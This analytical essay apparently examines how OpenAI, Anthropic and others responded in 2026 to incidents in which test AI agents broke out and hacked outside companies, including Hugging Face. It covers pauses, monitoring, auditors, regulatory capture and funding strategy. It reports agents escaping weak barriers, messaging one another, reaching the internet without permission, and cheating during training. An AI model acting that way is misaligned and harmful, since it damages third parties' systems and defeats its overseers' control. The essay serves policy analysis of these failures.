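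OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 10 scores 10, and one that always gives it 1 in 5 scores 5, so a lower score is better.

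Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing his company's scores and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last point is particularly worrying because reinforcement learning can make an agent much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in, so a limit on perplexity alone could encourage the kind of training that went wrong in July.

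| Response | Cost to the company | Outside evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | Two weeks of some training, longer for its largest run | The company's own account |
| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% on top of the work it covers | The company's own account, with assessors on the way |
| Anthropic's pause | Weeks of some training, plus delayed features | The company's own account |
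| Anthropic's evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy | METR's published assessment, with redactions |
| Rivals' support for Amodei's essay | None | None needed |
| White House accord | Controls and audits, if companies carry them out | Evaluators at Anthropic, announced at OpenAI |
| Limits on AI ability | None yet | Anthropic's published scores |

It is harder to tell whether the models became safer. OpenAI says it trained its agents to stop when a task is impossible, which fits Gray Swan's December results, where GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model. But Gray Swan has no comparable result from before the break-in, so the improvement could have started earlier.

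### Why did the companies act?

OpenAI announced its pause in August, so the September alarm can't have caused it, but earlier publicity could have. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The company learned how serious the problem was and became the subject of bad press in the same week, so the dates alone can't show which mattered more.

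OpenAI's agents had escaped through weak barriers, and its monitors hadn't been running on the tests involved, so it strengthened the barriers and extended the monitoring. It also had another reason for these measures, which the public didn't know about at the time. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Astra had played no part in the break-in.

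But OpenAI also received private warnings before July, and they changed very little. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. That is believable, but a company that expected serious consequences for missing such signs would probably have had better ways to pass them on to its leaders.

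Other companies offer a rough comparison. Meta's and Google's models also got into real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). OpenAI's break-in dominated the debate, and the company announced the largest changes. Anthropic also made substantial changes, although its incidents were less severe by Amodei's account. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have announced a comparable pause.

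This pattern could mean that attention drives safety spending or that severity does, because the worst incident also got the most attention. Google and Meta may have fixed their problems without saying so. Anthropic is the most informative case, since it acted before most people were paying attention to its incidents. But Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, so it has more to lose from a second incident than its rivals do.

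Fear of the law probably mattered more in September than in August. California didn't sue until three months after OpenAI's pause, though the FTC's inquiry began that summer and OpenAI's lawyers would surely have expected trouble after a break-in. By the time Amodei published his essay, the midterms were 52 days away and members of Congress were begging to stay in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Yet The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an essay from that June in which Amodei had already asked for mandatory outside testing and a government agency able to block dangerous models. The July break-in can't explain why he wanted regulation, though it may explain why he also began to call for a slowdown.

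Customers seem to have had little to do with what changed. The break-in didn't disrupt OpenAI's products, and there is no sign that many buyers left. Their influence shows in OpenAI's earlier safeguards, which protected the product it sold much better than they protected outsiders from its experiments. The version of ChatGPT that customers used had protections that the internal tests lacked. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

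Staff had more visible influence. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reported that more than 1,300 AI company employees had signed the statement in favor of pacing. OpenAI's staff had made Brockman withdraw a political donation, which shows they could change a decision by the company's leadership, but no public evidence directly connects them to the training pause.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that recruits have a similar effect. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He offers no examples that an outsider could check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give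 rivals a false impression of how much it matters.

The best explanation for the August spending is that both companies had discovered a dangerous weakness in their own systems, and OpenAI couldn't handle its weakness privately. Politics and staff pressure explain more of what leaders said in September.

### Were the warnings a ploy?

David Sacks, a technology investor and White House adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. A slowdown negotiated by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

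The companies kept pressing the issue after the 3 November vote, which weakens the charge that their earlier statements were election-season theater. Amodei published a second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits, and Anthropic delayed its next model. The delay partly answers Sacks's dare, though holding back one model for six weeks falls far short of pacing an industry.

Regulatory capture is a more serious concern, because a rule can protect the public and also help the companies that asked for it. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reported that the investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere and that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking public favor and trying to set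 the terms of their own oversight. The companies have been fairly successful at setting those terms so far, since the accord lets them choose their own auditors.

Critics also distrust the auditors. Olson notes that some safety organizations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of the companies' models, and take money from funders worried about human extinction. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

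METR's behavior since then is somewhat reassuring. It disclosed the redactions, and its finding about how fast Anthropic's models were improving was awkward for a company calling for restraint. But METR still has access only by invitation, and unlike the nuclear industry's inspectors, it has no insurer or regulator to rely on if a company ignores it.

Competition from China is the hardest objection to answer. Berkowitz saw no sign that Chinese developers were having second thoughts, and Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Some American businesses also rely on cheap Chinese models and would resist any rule restricting those models. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed a White House plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents, which is useful but wouldn't slow AI development.

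The threat of a Chinese rival may be a reason not to stop training for a year, but it is a much weaker objection to safety work that takes little time, such as keeping the monitors on during a hacking test.

### Does preventing incidents make companies less careful?

Some people who fund and study AI safety conclude from the summer of 2026 that companies spend on safety only until further spending would cost more than the visible failures it is expected to prevent. Suppose a company reaches that point at about two embarrassing incidents a year. If a charity pays for research that would prevent one of them, the company can cut its own safety budget until it expects two again, in which case the charity has saved the company money without making anyone safer.

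They think public awareness works similarly. Visible incidents alarm voters and governments, which then demand more safety, and the demand fades as incidents become rarer. Outside money that prevents small, visible failures could therefore delay the laws needed to prevent large ones. People who accept this argument would rather fund political advocacy, ways to verify treaties, or ambitious research that companies wouldn't do themselves. They accept that the argument fails once AI could take control, because people may not get the chance to learn from that failure.

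The Hugging Face break-in supports the first half of the argument. OpenAI found that the monitoring system it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If that system had been running in July, there might have been no break-in, no lawsuit from California and no training pause, and Amodei would have had only one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown.

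The second half has much less support. Nobody has shown that an AI company cut its safety spending because outsiders had made its models safer. OpenAI tightened its rules in August partly because of a test result for Astra, so a company can become more careful without a public failure. Nobody can guarantee that warnings will be mild, so a funder who let small incidents happen in the hope of better laws would risk damage to other people's computers, and perhaps much worse harm.

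The argument also blurs the difference between preventing an incident and hiding it, since a company could catch a dangerous attempt and then publish it. A near miss would get fewer headlines than a break-in, so some of the pressure would still be lost, but reporting rules could preserve much of the warning. Hashim and Irwin reported that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, asked the defense official Emil Michael in October to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. If that system covers the attempts companies stop as well as those that succeed, better monitoring will give the public more warnings.
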